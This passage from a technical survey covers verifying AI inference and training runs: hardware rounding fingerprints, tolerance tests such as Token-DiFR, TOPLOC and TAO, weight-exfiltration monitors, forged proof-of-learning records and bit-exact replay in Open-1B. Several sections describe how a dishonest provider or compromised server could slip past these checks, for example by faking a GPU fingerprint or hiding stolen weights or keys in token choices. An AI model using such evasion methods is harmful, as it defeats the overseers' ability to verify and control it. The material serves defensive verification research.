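The first four seldom change while a service is running. The verifier also needs the input and the sampling settings, such as the temperature. Once the verifier has all this information, the prover can no longer blame a mismatch on rounding, provided that the prover's kernels do not use atomic additions.

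The list is enough only if the software versions determine which kernels run. A program that chooses kernels by timing them would also have to record its choices. Custom kernels are a bigger obstacle because the verifier needs their code or a precise description of it, which a company may consider a trade secret.

### Rounding as a fingerprint

If a prover names the wrong GPU or attention kernel, the emulated result will usually differ from the claimed one. Cankaya therefore describes rounding errors as a fingerprint of the prover's hardware and software, though the fingerprint does not always identify a single product. When Cankaya ran the same model and prompt on seven GPUs, two versions of the H100 and the newer H200 gave identical bits, as did two versions of the A100. An A40 and an L40S each differed from all the others.

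Researchers had already used rounding to identify hardware without a record from the prover. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on the bit patterns in models' output scores. They also searched for images that one GPU would label differently from another. With access to the model, they could tell GPUs apart with 83.9–100% accuracy, but they could not distinguish the RTX 8000 from the RTX 2080 Ti, two older NVIDIA cards whose calculations were equivalent.

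The text of a model's answers can be enough to identify the software and GPU that produced them. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, asked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. It gave "No" a probability of 62% in one set-up with an A100, and "Yes" 56% in another with an H100. Using many prompts where two answers had similar probabilities, they identified the inference program, attention kernel and GPU type correctly every time at temperature zero, with as few as 113 prompts. At a temperature of 0.6, average accuracy fell to 76% for the program, 58% for the attention kernel and 59% for the GPU, compared with 25%, 17% and 33% for guessing.

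Wimbauer and colleagues first had to build and query all 30 combinations of components in their test. They consider this infeasible for proprietary systems such as OpenAI's. A verifier in an audit has an easier task, because the prover declares its set-up and the verifier only has to test whether the bits are consistent with it.

A verifier who reruns the work on a different chip without emulation can see only part of the fingerprint. Cankaya replayed runs between A100s and H100s with one setting wrong, then divided the resulting mismatch by the mismatch that changing chips causes on its own. A ratio near 1 means the verifier cannot detect the false setting.

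| Setting reported wrongly | Ratio when reading prompts | Ratio when generating text |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the compressed weights | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention kernel | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Kernel that reads the compressed weights | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Number of GPUs sharing each layer | 0.90 | Not tested |

To check batch size, the verifier therefore needs an exact emulation or the same kind of chip, and even the same chip is not always enough. Processing a finished answer in one pass is faster than generating it again token by token, but Cankaya could no longer detect the effect of the original batch size when using the faster method on an A100.

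Batch-invariant kernels give the same result for a request at any batch size, so their outputs don't reveal the batch size. A prover who uses them could process unreported requests in the same batch without changing any bit of the reported answers. Similarly, if kernels use the same tree of additions for any number of GPUs, their outputs don't reveal how many GPUs were used.

Cankaya suggests that a prover could choose, or be required to use, kernels whose output depends on whatever the verifier wants to check. Such a requirement would be unpopular with developers who want invariance for reinforcement learning. It would also miss some cases, because ordinary kernels often give the same bits for different batch sizes when prompts are long.

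A prover might also fake a fingerprint. The emulators are too slow to forge answers in bulk, but a prover with a newer chip that has the same arithmetic would not need an emulator. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the B200's tensor cores treat 16-bit numbers exactly as the H100's do. A prover with B200s might therefore write kernels that reproduce an H100's answers at full speed, if the kernels also matched the H100's order of additions and function tables.

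### What the emulator cannot yet reproduce

Cankaya's emulator works only for NVIDIA GPUs. For AMD GPUs, researchers have exact models of single matrix instructions. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) covers three generations and reports no mismatch in 10 million sets of random inputs.

AMD's designs differ from one another as much as they differ from NVIDIA's. The MI100 adds FP16 products in groups of four and rounds only the final total, so it would keep a product of 2⁻¹⁰ even in the same group as 2²⁰ and −2²⁰. Xie and colleagues found that the next generation, the MI200 series, adds products in pairs, rounds after every addition and replaces subnormals with zero. The MI300 series rounds down when it combines the products with the running total, which can bias the results. An emulator for AMD would also need function tables, a kernel catalogue and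 a model of the attention software.

The emulator covers dense models, which use all their weights for every token, but many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Cankaya inspected the code of one Qwen mixture-of-experts model and found no arithmetic that the emulator lacks. Extending the emulator to such models therefore looks feasible, but nobody has shown that the extension would be bit-exact.

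Some proprietary kernels are also missing, including a family called nvjet that cuBLAS sometimes uses on H100s for inputs shorter than about 250 tokens. With 100 tokens, 37.9% of the numbers from one multiplication were wrong. The nvjet kernels are deterministic, so probes like those used for tensor cores could probably recover their order of addition.

New hardware and software will require more of this work. Even on one H100, the same FP8 multiplication can round differently depending on which instruction the program uses. One instruction adds 32 products at once and keeps 13 binary places, while another converts the numbers to FP16 and adds them in two interleaved groups. Khattak and Mikaitis have automated much of the testing, but an expert still has to examine each mismatch and work out what the circuit does.

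The emulator does not cover training because it has no backward pass. Many backward kernels use atomic additions, so the prover would first have to switch to deterministic versions. The emulator would then have to model those kernels and the additions between GPUs.

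## Accepting results that almost match

A verifier who cannot copy or exactly emulate the prover's hardware and software can still rerun the work and accept any result that is close enough. The tolerance is the largest mismatch that the verifier will attribute to rounding. Any tolerance above zero makes two errors possible. In a false positive, the verifier accuses an honest prover whose numbers differed more than usual. In a false negative, the verifier passes a dishonest prover whose changes were small enough to look like rounding. A higher tolerance reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

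Both sides have to agree on the tolerance in advance, because after a mismatch each would argue for the value that suited it. In *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026), a paper on AI systems that work in several stages, the commitment to each stage includes a distance measure and a threshold. A rerun counts as a match if its distance from the original result is no greater than the threshold.

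### Near-ties and wide gaps

One mismatched token can be much stronger evidence against the prover's claim than another. Suppose a model always picks the candidate token with the highest score. In one answer, the verifier's rerun scores "Queens" at 15.02 and "New" at 15.01, but the prover's text has "New". In another, the rerun scores "Paris" at 15 and "Rome" at 9, but the prover's text has "Rome". A rounding difference of just over 0.01 would explain "New", but explaining "Rome" would require a difference of more than 6.

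Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured how often honest servers produce such mismatches. They reran answers from four models and grouped the tokens by the gap between the two highest scores. Roughly 10–40% of tokens differed from the rerun where the gap was smallest, depending on the model, and fewer than 0.1% differed where it was widest.

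Even a mismatch with a wide gap does not prove cheating. In the tests for *DiFR*, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model ran on A100s without any cheating, and the verifier used H200s. About one token in 10,000 still had a gap of more than 6.5. A verifier therefore has to combine evidence from many tokens.

### Token-DiFR

Token-DiFR, one of the two methods in *DiFR*, turns these gaps into a test. As in SGLang's deterministic mode, the prover adds seeded noise to each candidate's score and picks the highest total. A verifier with the same seed adds the same noise, so only differences in the underlying scores can lead the two to different tokens. The total for candidate i is

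total(i) = score(i) + T · noise(i),

where T is the temperature. The divergence score of a token is the verifier's highest total minus its total for the token that the prover returned. If the numbers in the example above are totals, the divergence is 0.01 for "New" and 6 for "Rome". It is zero whenever the two sides agree, which happened for over 98% of tokens in honest runs. The verifier caps very large values, averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold.

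The verifier needs a trusted reference copy of the model and the sampling code, with the settings that the prover claims to use. It runs the prompt and the finished answer through this reference in one pass, which gives the scores at every position. This pass typically processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation. The verifier sets the threshold by measuring how far honest runs on trusted machines diverge from the reference.

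Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models' answers to 2,000 prompts. The honest runs used A100s or H200s, with the model on one GPU or split across four. Each dishonest run changed one thing: it compressed the weights to 4 bits, stored the attention keys and values in an 8-bit format, raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, or used the wrong seed. The table gives the AUC for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the hardest of the three. AUC is the chance that a random sample of dishonest tokens scores higher than a random sample of honest ones, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

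| Change | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit keys and values | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

The best-known result is the AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights with 300 tokens. This AUC averages over all possible thresholds, including ones at which many honest provers would be falsely accused. If only thresholds with a false-positive rate below 1% are counted, the AUC is 0.977 with 300 tokens and 1.000 with 1,000.

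At that false-positive rate, the method could not detect the higher temperature even with 10,000 tokens, because the differences between honest runs on A100s and H200s were large enough to hide it. When the verifier used the same GPU type and software as the prover, a few thousand tokens were enough. Tolerance methods therefore also work better with matching hardware, although they do not require it.

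Deciding which differences to accept as honest can be difficult. Karvonen and colleagues also ran the Qwen model correctly in Hugging Face's inference program instead of vLLM. In those runs, one token in 100 had a gap of at least 2.26, compared with 1.35 for the model with 4-bit weights. Both figures leave out tokens that the verifier's sampling filters would have excluded, which were more common with 4-bit weights. A tolerance wide enough to accept the Hugging Face runs would make compression much harder to detect, so they left those runs out of their main honest group.

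At temperature zero, sampling adds no noise, so an outsider can apply the test without a shared seed. Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's were consistent with the 8-bit format it advertised. The other three services diverged more, but two used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score shows that a service departs from the reference, but the verifier still has to find out why. A dishonest service could also pass the test by running the proper model only for requests at temperature zero.

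### False alarms over time

The more checks a verifier runs, the more likely it is to accuse an honest prover at least once. If each check has a false-positive rate of 1% and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 checks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A verifier that raised an alarm at any mismatch would accuse honest provers far more often, since 41–87% of the honest responses that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues examined contained a mismatch.

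Their method keeps a running measure of the evidence, which starts at 1 and changes after every response. Suppose that 5% of honest responses contain a mismatch with a gap above a certain size. At the most aggressive setting, a response with such a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 10.5, and any other response halves it. For an honest prover the average factor is

0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1,

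so the evidence has no tendency to grow. The method adjusts the factors as responses arrive, and the evidence builds up if such mismatches remain more frequent than 5%.

The monitor averages seven of these measures, each for a different gap size, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. Ville's inequality limits the probability that an honest prover ever triggers the alarm to 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing for errors in measuring the honest rates raises this limit to 1 in 100. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the server's software resemble those used to measure the honest rates, so a routine software update could require measuring those rates again.

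### Comparing internal numbers

A degraded model usually picks the same token as the proper one, but its internal numbers differ at every position. Activation-DiFR, the other method in *DiFR*, compares these numbers in compressed form. The prover and the verifier each multiply their hidden state, which has thousands of numbers, by the same random matrix. The result may have as few as two numbers, but unlike a hash, it roughly preserves distances between hidden states. The verifier then measures the distance between the two compressed versions.

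For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, and 16 were enough to detect 8-bit keys and values. The method could not reliably detect a wrong seed or temperature, because it checks how the scores were calculated, not how a token was chosen.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) keeps only the 128 largest values in the last layer's hidden state, once every 32 tokens. Rounding disturbs large values less than small ones, because small values are often left over when larger numbers nearly cancel. In two runs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 99.5% of the 128 largest values had the same exponent in both runs, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096 values. The prover encodes the positions and values in a 258-byte polynomial, whereas the full hidden states for 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes. The verifier finds the 128 largest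 values in its own run, evaluates the polynomial at their positions and compares the results with its own values.

For BF16, TOPLOC rejects a result if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents agree, it compares the remaining digits as whole numbers from 0 to 127 and rejects the result if the average difference is above 10 or the median is above 8. Ong and colleagues tested three models on A100 and RTX 4090 cards and with three attention kernels. Honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Substituting a different model produced at least 125, and secretly adding a short instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67.

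TOPLOC therefore made no errors in these tests. However, Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds using results from the same experiments, so the perfect score is weaker evidence about other models and chips. They found only a small margin between BF16 and an 8-bit format, and they expect slight fine-tuning or minor prompt changes to be much harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues add that a single set of thresholds for all models is too coarse to detect quantization. With thresholds fitted to each case, TOPLOC can detect it but needs more data than Activation-DiFR. In the hardest comparison, with an A100 prover and an H200 verifier, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token to detect 8-bit keys and values with an AUC of 0.999, while Activation-DiFR needed 7.25.

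A more basic limitation of both methods is that they can show that the proper model processed the text, but not that it chose the words. A provider could write the text with a cheaper model, run the proper model over it once to obtain the internal numbers, and pass either check.

TOPLOC has nevertheless been useful in practice. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning run in which machines outside the developers' control generated the answers. Validators could check the work up to 100 times faster than those machines produced it. They could save more time by checking only a random sample, with rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work.

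### Tolerances for single operations

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate tolerance for each operator, a single step such as a matrix multiplication or a normalization. If a challenger's rerun differs too much from the prover's result, the two parties narrow the disagreement down to one operator and check only that.

TAO uses two kinds of tolerance. One comes from the mathematics of rounding. When a program adds n numbers one after another, the total is off by at most

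γ · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

and u is the largest relative error in a single rounding, 2⁻²⁴ in FP32. For 4,096 numbers, γ is about 0.00024. This is the worst case, in which every rounding error pushes the total the same way. If the errors are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and a γ of about 4u√n, or 0.000015, is enough with a probability of at least 99.93%.

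The other kind of tolerance comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of NVIDIA GPU and recorded how much each operator's results differed between GPUs. To set the tolerances, they multiplied the largest differences by three as a safety margin. For language models, the measured tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the calculated ones.

The tolerances were tested by having an optimizer search for small changes that would make the model predict a chosen alternative while every operator stayed within its limits. It never succeeded against the measured tolerances. Against calculated tolerances that assume errors partly cancel, it succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Against worst-case calculated tolerances, it succeeded in up to 12.6% of attempts on the same model and up to 58.6% on BERT-large, an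 older language model. The measured tolerances also produced no false accusations in 1,000 honest runs.

These results are encouraging but don't rule out false accusations or successful attacks. With no false accusations in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 per million requests. Most attacks on the Qwen model targeted unlikely alternatives, which typically scored about 18 or more below the top candidate. The failed attempts narrowed this gap by about 0.8 on average, which would be enough to reverse a near-tie. Yao and colleagues suggest that the prover commit in advance to a rule for choosing between nearly tied candidates, but the gap could still be small enough for the rule to apply in one honest run and not in another.

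TAO's tests used FP32, while most language models run in 16 bits or fewer. A new type of GPU or a new library may also need fresh measurements before the verifier can trust the tolerances.

### What a prover could hide in the tolerance

Supporters of tolerance point out that it adds little overhead and works with existing systems. Token-DiFR runs with unmodified vLLM and creates no extra work for the prover. TAO's settings slowed the Qwen model by only 0.3%, far less than the published slowdowns for most batch-invariant servers. Neither method requires the verifier to own the prover's type of GPU or know the order in which that GPU adds numbers.

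Critics object that a prover can exploit any mismatch the verifier agrees to ignore. A compromised server could encode stolen data in its choice of tokens, or a prover could make a small malicious change to the model.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, calculated how much data a server could hide in its output without being detected. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the limit was less than 0.5% of the information that the output could otherwise carry, which makes stealing a model's weights over 200 times slower. They derived the limit by counting the tokens that the verifier would accept at each position, since a choice among m tokens can carry at most log₂ m bits. Rounding left more than one plausible token at only about 2% of positions.

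The limit assumes that the verifier and its logs are trustworthy, that the server has no other way to send data out, and that an attacker cannot predict which answers the verifier will check. The limit also depends on the prompts. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, found that the slowdown fell to 60–118 times across six models when the attacker chose the prompts.

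Slowing a leak protects large secrets much better than small ones. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues detected every simulated leak by attackers who did not know the sampling seed, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. Some attackers who knew the seed and leaked a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for all 250 responses in the test. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte of weights would take more than 250 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000.

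The strength of the objection therefore depends on what the verifier wants to detect. A service that secretly compresses its model to save money has to use the compressed model for much of its traffic, and the effect adds up until a tolerance test detects it. An adversary who wants to send a small secret or hide a small change may never need to exceed the tolerance.

### Records of training

Tolerance is riskier in training, where a deviation that the verifier overlooks carries over into every later step. Comparing only the final models would not work because, as *SciCheck* (2026) points out, two honest runs with different random starting weights end in different and equally valid models. But the verifier can repeat a few steps from a known checkpoint, with known data, and get the same result apart from rounding. The number of steps between checks has to be small. *Trusting What You Cannot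 See* (2026), which describes a system for auditing proprietary models, reports that the error in the recomputed weights grew with this number, although it stayed within the tolerance. The prover has a reason to prefer longer intervals between checks, because they reduce the amount of hashing during training.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Hengrui Jia and colleagues, applied this idea to let a company prove that it had done the work of training a model. The company's record has four parts, which *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) lists:

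- the weights at regular intervals;
- information about which data the run used between them;
- signatures of those data;
- the model's design and the training settings.

The verifier starts from one saved set of weights, repeats the steps to the next and measures how far its result is from the recorded one. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) writes the condition for a valid record as

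d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε,

where θᵢ is a saved set of weights, xᵢ the data that the run used next, g the training procedure, d a measure of distance and ε the tolerance.

According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the verifier chooses a tolerance larger than the differences that rounding causes in honest reruns but much smaller than the distance between two complete runs with different random choices. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that the distance reduces a huge set of weights to one number, so several different checkpoints may still fall within the tolerance.

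Later papers exploited this tolerance to forge training records that the verifier accepted, using less computation than honest training. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* reported early forgeries. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* argued that those forgeries depended on how the verifier had set up its checks, and presented others that worked across different settings. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites the conclusion that a full remedy depends on a better understanding of how training works, and lists a version of proof-of-learning that withstands adversaries as an open problem.

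One response to the forgeries was to add checks that do not rely on the distance between weights. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed proof-of-training-data, a protocol for convincing a verifier that particular data produced a model. The trainer commits to its random seed in advance, so it cannot later choose one that suits a false record. The verifier also tests whether the model predicts the listed data unusually well, an effect that appears shortly after training on an example and then fades. If the run did not use that data at the recorded point, the effect should be missing. The test is statistical, so it does not need identical bits, but it too needs a cutoff to separate a real effect from chance.

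Choi and colleagues report that their checks caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature. That is a substantial improvement, but it cannot rule out attacks that nobody had yet devised. The other approach is to make the rerun exact, so that no tolerance is needed. The trainer can either log its rounding decisions, as Srivastava and colleagues proposed, or use operations that give the same bits on every machine.

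## Replaying a training run bit for bit

An exact rerun of training has to match the original at more points than a rerun of inference does. In each training step, every GPU runs a backward pass to compute a gradient, which shows how each weight should change to reduce the error. The cluster sums the gradients from all its GPUs, and the optimizer uses the total to update the weights.

### What training adds to the problem

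The verifier needs the same examples in the same order. Data order affects the result far more than rounding does. In a comparison by Srivastava and colleagues, reordering the data changed the trained weights about 120 times as much as switching to another type of GPU.

The replay then has to add up the gradients in the same way. Each GPU calculates a gradient for its own share of the batch, often with kernels that use atomic additions. Communication software then combines the results across the cluster. Rhyner and colleagues note that this software selects how to add them based on message size, the number of GPUs and the network layout, so moving a job to another cluster can change the total.

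When a machine fails and the operators restart a run from a checkpoint, they need more than the weights to continue it exactly. They also have to restore the optimizer's state, the position in the data and the state of every random number generator. AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradients and one of the squared gradients.

Small errors also grow quickly. Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, trained small mixture-of-experts models and changed one weight by the smallest possible amount. Xin measured the effect with KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. The divergence was about four billionths after 8 steps, about 0.02 after 64 and 0.28 at the end of the run (1,221 steps). Changing the random seed, which gives the model different starting weights, produced a divergence of 0.35. The altered runs predicted text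 about as well as the original, so a verifier could not have detected the change from the loss.

### Logging the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues tried to stop such errors before they spread. In their method, the trainer calculates each layer in 64-bit precision (FP64) and rounds the output to FP32. The FP64 results from two GPUs normally differ only in the last digits, which the rounding removes. Rounded to three digits, for example, 2.31204 from one GPU and 2.31206 from another both become 2.31.

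Rounding alone fails when the two results are on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If one GPU gets 2.34499 and the other gets 2.34501, the results round to 2.34 and 2.35, so rounding turns a difference of 0.00002 into one of 0.01. This is rare for any single number, but a training step produces millions of numbers.

The trainer therefore keeps a log of which way it rounded. If the log has "down" for this number, the auditor replaces 2.35 with 2.34 and both continue from the same value. Copying every decision would cause errors, though. Suppose the trainer gets 2.33999 and rounds up to 2.34, while the auditor gets 2.34001. If the auditor also rounded up, it would get 2.35, whereas ordinary rounding would give the correct 2.34. The trainer avoids this by recording a direction only when the number is far enough from its rounded value, and otherwise recording "ignore". The method works only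 if the difference between the two GPUs' results is always small compared with the gap between neighbouring FP32 values.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method by training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from scratch and fine-tuning the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on Shakespeare. For every pairing of their three types of GPU, the trainer and the auditor ended with identical FP32 weights. With simple rounding and no log, the runs still diverged. Each run used one GPU, and the researchers left distributed training to future work.

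A GPT-2 step took 11 seconds for the trainer and 13.5 for the auditor, compared with 8 seconds without rounding and logging. For ResNet-50, the times were 28, 31 and 24 seconds, respectively. These figures probably understate the slowdown relative to ordinary training, because the baseline seems to include the slow FP64 arithmetic.

Storage is a bigger problem. Each log entry has only three possible values, so five entries fit in one byte. After further compression, the log took 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and 20 megabytes for GPT-2. Saving GPT-2's weights at every step would have taken about 140 times as much space. But the log grows with the amount of data in a step, and these GPT-2 steps covered only 512 tokens. At the same rate per token, a step of 4.7 million tokens, the usual size for Open-1B, would need about 180 gigabytes even for a model as small as GPT-2. A run of 400 billion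 tokens would need about 16 petabytes.

Almost all of this is unnecessary, since the auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 numbers per step, but nobody knows in advance which ones. Coarser rounding made corrections rarer, and tests at the coarsest settings needed none, though a longer run could still produce a number that falls on a rounding boundary.

The log also gives a dishonest trainer some freedom. A trainer who knows the auditor's GPU could find the numbers where the auditor would accept either direction and choose the combination that produces the most useful model. With *n* such numbers there are 2ⁿ combinations. All of them still come from the declared data and recipe, so Srivastava and colleagues argue that a trainer could not use this freedom to plant a backdoor of its choice, but they do not consider the question settled.

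### The arithmetic behind Open-1B

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a paper on settling disputes between parties who trained the same model, objects that rounding logs are large and require more precision than the finished model needs. Its alternative is the RepOps library, which leaves the trainer with no rounding decisions to log. Gensyn later used RepOps for Open-1B.

In a matrix multiplication, RepOps computes many entries of the result in parallel but adds the products within each entry one after another. It also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines, and it never fuses a multiplication with an addition. Where chips differ in what they can do, RepOps matches the behavior of the least capable one. For example, Apple's GPUs replace subnormal numbers with zero, so RepOps does the same on every chip.

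Even computing an average can cause a mismatch. To average six numbers, an ordinary processor divides their sum by 6, whereas NVIDIA's software multiplies it by a rounded value of 1/6. With rounding to three digits, 5 ÷ 6 is 0.833, but 5 × 0.167 is 0.835. Open-1B's software avoids this mismatch by multiplying by the same rounded value everywhere.

Software cannot control the order in which tensor cores add numbers. For most matrix multiplications, Donaghy and colleagues avoided the problem by converting weights and activations (the numbers that pass between layers) to 8-bit integers, whose sums do not depend on order. Open-1B's kernel for the backward pass of attention uses 64-bit fixed-point totals for the same reason.

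In an early attempt at training in 8 bits, the software learned the scale that converts each group of weights to integers. After about 2,000 steps, the scales had drifted so far that rounding errors overwhelmed the weights and the gradients grew out of control. A standard remedy is to round up or down at random, but that would have required a repeatable source of random numbers inside the optimizer. Donaghy and colleagues instead recalculated the scales from the weights at every step, which added about 2% to the training time.

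### A fixed order for data and gradients

Open-1B's data form a single stream that does not depend on the cluster. Random number generators with fixed seeds choose the source of each document (such as web pages, code or mathematics) and shuffle the documents within each source. The software joins the documents and cuts the result into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. It then assigns the windows to GPUs. With 48 GPUs, the first GPU gets windows 0, 48, 96 and so on, and with eight it gets 0, 8, 16 and so on, but each step uses the same windows in both cases.

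Deterministic data loading is starting to appear in widely used software. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a data loader that delivers identical batches to clusters of different sizes, as long as the data recipe stays the same.

Gradients are harder to make independent of the cluster, because each GPU adds up its own share first. Open-1B's software records how the GPUs were arranged and uses a fixed order of addition for that arrangement. For most of the run, a step had 288 small batches of 16,384 tokens each. Each of the 48 GPUs processed six of them, and each of the six machines held eight GPUs. The additions had three levels:

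1. Each GPU added the gradients of its six small batches in sequence.
2. Each machine added the results of its eight GPUs in numerical order.
3. The cluster combined the totals of the six machines, G0 to G5, in pairs: ((G0 + G1) + (G2 + G3)) + (G4 + G5).

NVIDIA's communication software does not guarantee this order. Its sums differed from those computed on a single device by about one part in 100 billion, which is enough to change the hashes. Donaghy and colleagues replaced NVIDIA's software with their own routines. Within a machine, the GPUs exchange the pieces without doing any arithmetic, and then each GPU adds the pieces it received, always in the same order. Between machines, the fixed pairing took 13% longer than NVIDIA's method with two machines and about 3.5 times as long with six. Six machines are slower partly because six is not a power of two, which means the last pair needs extra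 rounds of communication.

### Replaying 48 GPUs on one device

To check a step, an auditor's device repeats the work of each GPU in turn. It loads the weights and optimizer state from before the step, processes the six small batches that belonged to the first GPU and adds up their gradients. Then it does the same for the second GPU and adds the result to a running total. After eight GPUs, it has the first machine's gradient.

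The device keeps that gradient until it has calculated the second machine's, adds the two, and sets the sum aside until the third and fourth machines' gradients are ready. It continues adding gradients in the same pairs as the cluster did, saving sums to disk until they are needed, so memory never holds more than two gradients or sums at once. After processing all six gradients, the device averages them, runs the optimizer and hashes the result. If the hash matches the published one, the auditor has reproduced the step.

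During training, each GPU hashed its share of the data, weights, gradients and optimizer state at every step. The hashing took about six seconds, or 21% of the total time on the full cluster, mainly because the program copied everything to the CPU first. Gensyn plans to do the hashing on the GPUs.

Engineering problems split the run into seven segments. Each restart began from a saved checkpoint and repeated some steps, and Donaghy and colleagues used the hashes of those steps to confirm that the run had resumed correctly. The recipe also had a rule for abnormal batches, which skipped five updates if the size of the gradient exceeded 5. Two batches triggered it, with gradients of 5.78 and 6.88. If a batch's gradient were very close to 5, an inexact rerun could apply the rule differently and end up five updates apart from the original run.

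Rhyner and colleagues point out that the Open-1B paper does not report a replay on a different number of devices. The restarts are good evidence that the run was repeatable, but they do not test the claim that one device can reproduce the work of 48. Outsiders can test that claim because Gensyn has released the data, checkpoints and audit software.

### What Open-1B cost

Gensyn trained Open-1B, with its 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. The run took 29.5 days on 48 H100s, including 1.7 days lost to failures and other engineering problems. The GPUs achieved only about 5% of their theoretical peak speed. Donaghy and colleagues compared RepOps with an optimized PyTorch version of the same model, without hashing:

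| Software | Tokens per second, 8 GPUs | Share of peak speed | Tokens per second, 48 GPUs | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, BF16 | 288,000 | 40.5% | 1,136,000 | 26.6% |
| RepOps, BF16 | 23,600 | 3.3% | 129,100 | 3.0% |
| RepOps, 8-bit | 42,100 | 5.9% | 217,500 | 5.1% |

The 8-bit version that Gensyn used was 6.8 times slower than PyTorch on eight GPUs and 5.2 times slower on 48. The gap narrowed because the slow network between machines reduced PyTorch's throughput more. Hashing at every step, as in the actual run, lowered the 8-bit version's throughput on 48 GPUs to 169,400 tokens per second, making it 6.7 times slower than PyTorch without hashing. At PyTorch's speed, the same amount of training would have taken about four days.

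The 8-bit model also performed worse. By the end of training, its loss was about 0.2 nats higher than that of the BF16 version in PyTorch, which means it gave the correct next token about 18% less probability on average. This gap comes from using 8-bit numbers rather than from reproducibility itself, but RepOps would have been even slower in BF16. The slow software also limited how much data Gensyn could train on. OLMo 2 1B, an open model trained on ten times as many tokens, averaged 31.9 on a set of standard tests, compared with 25.4 for Open-1B.

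Eight H100s processed 42,100 tokens per second, or about 5,260 each. At that speed, a single H100 needs about 15 minutes to replay a typical step of 4.72 million tokens, and about 30 minutes for each of the larger steps in the last tenth of training. Replaying the whole run on one H100 would take about 2.4 years, not counting hashing. A laptop or gaming card would be slower.

Checking one particular step can take much longer than 15 minutes, because Gensyn released the full state only for every hundredth step. An auditor checking step 12,345 has to start from the checkpoint at step 12,300 and replay the steps in between, which takes about 11 hours. The checkpoints also make it easy to share the work. About 810 auditors with one H100 each could replay the whole run in roughly two days. Together they would use about 4.5 times as much GPU time as training the model with ordinary PyTorch would.

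### Why the 2025 paper reported a much smaller slowdown

Arun and colleagues reported that training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 67% longer with RepOps than with PyTorch, and inference took 58% longer. These slowdowns are much smaller than the five- to sevenfold slowdown for Open-1B, but the comparisons used different baselines. In the 2025 tests by Arun and colleagues, RepOps and PyTorch both used FP32 on a single A100. The A100's tensor cores do not multiply full FP32 numbers, so PyTorch had to use the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, as RepOps did.

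The baseline for Open-1B was PyTorch in BF16, the usual choice for training language models. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion BF16 operations per second on its tensor cores, compared with 19.5 trillion in FP32 on its ordinary units, and the H100 has a similar advantage. RepOps could not use this advantage for floating-point numbers, and in BF16 it was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on eight H100s. Switching to 8-bit integers made up only part of the difference.

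The 67% figure was also among the better results in 2025. The same Llama model took 374% longer to train on a T4, an older and smaller GPU, and DistilBERT, a small language model, took 312% longer on the A100. None of these tests involved communication between GPUs. For a developer who would otherwise train in BF16, the Open-1B figures are the better guide.

### Larger models

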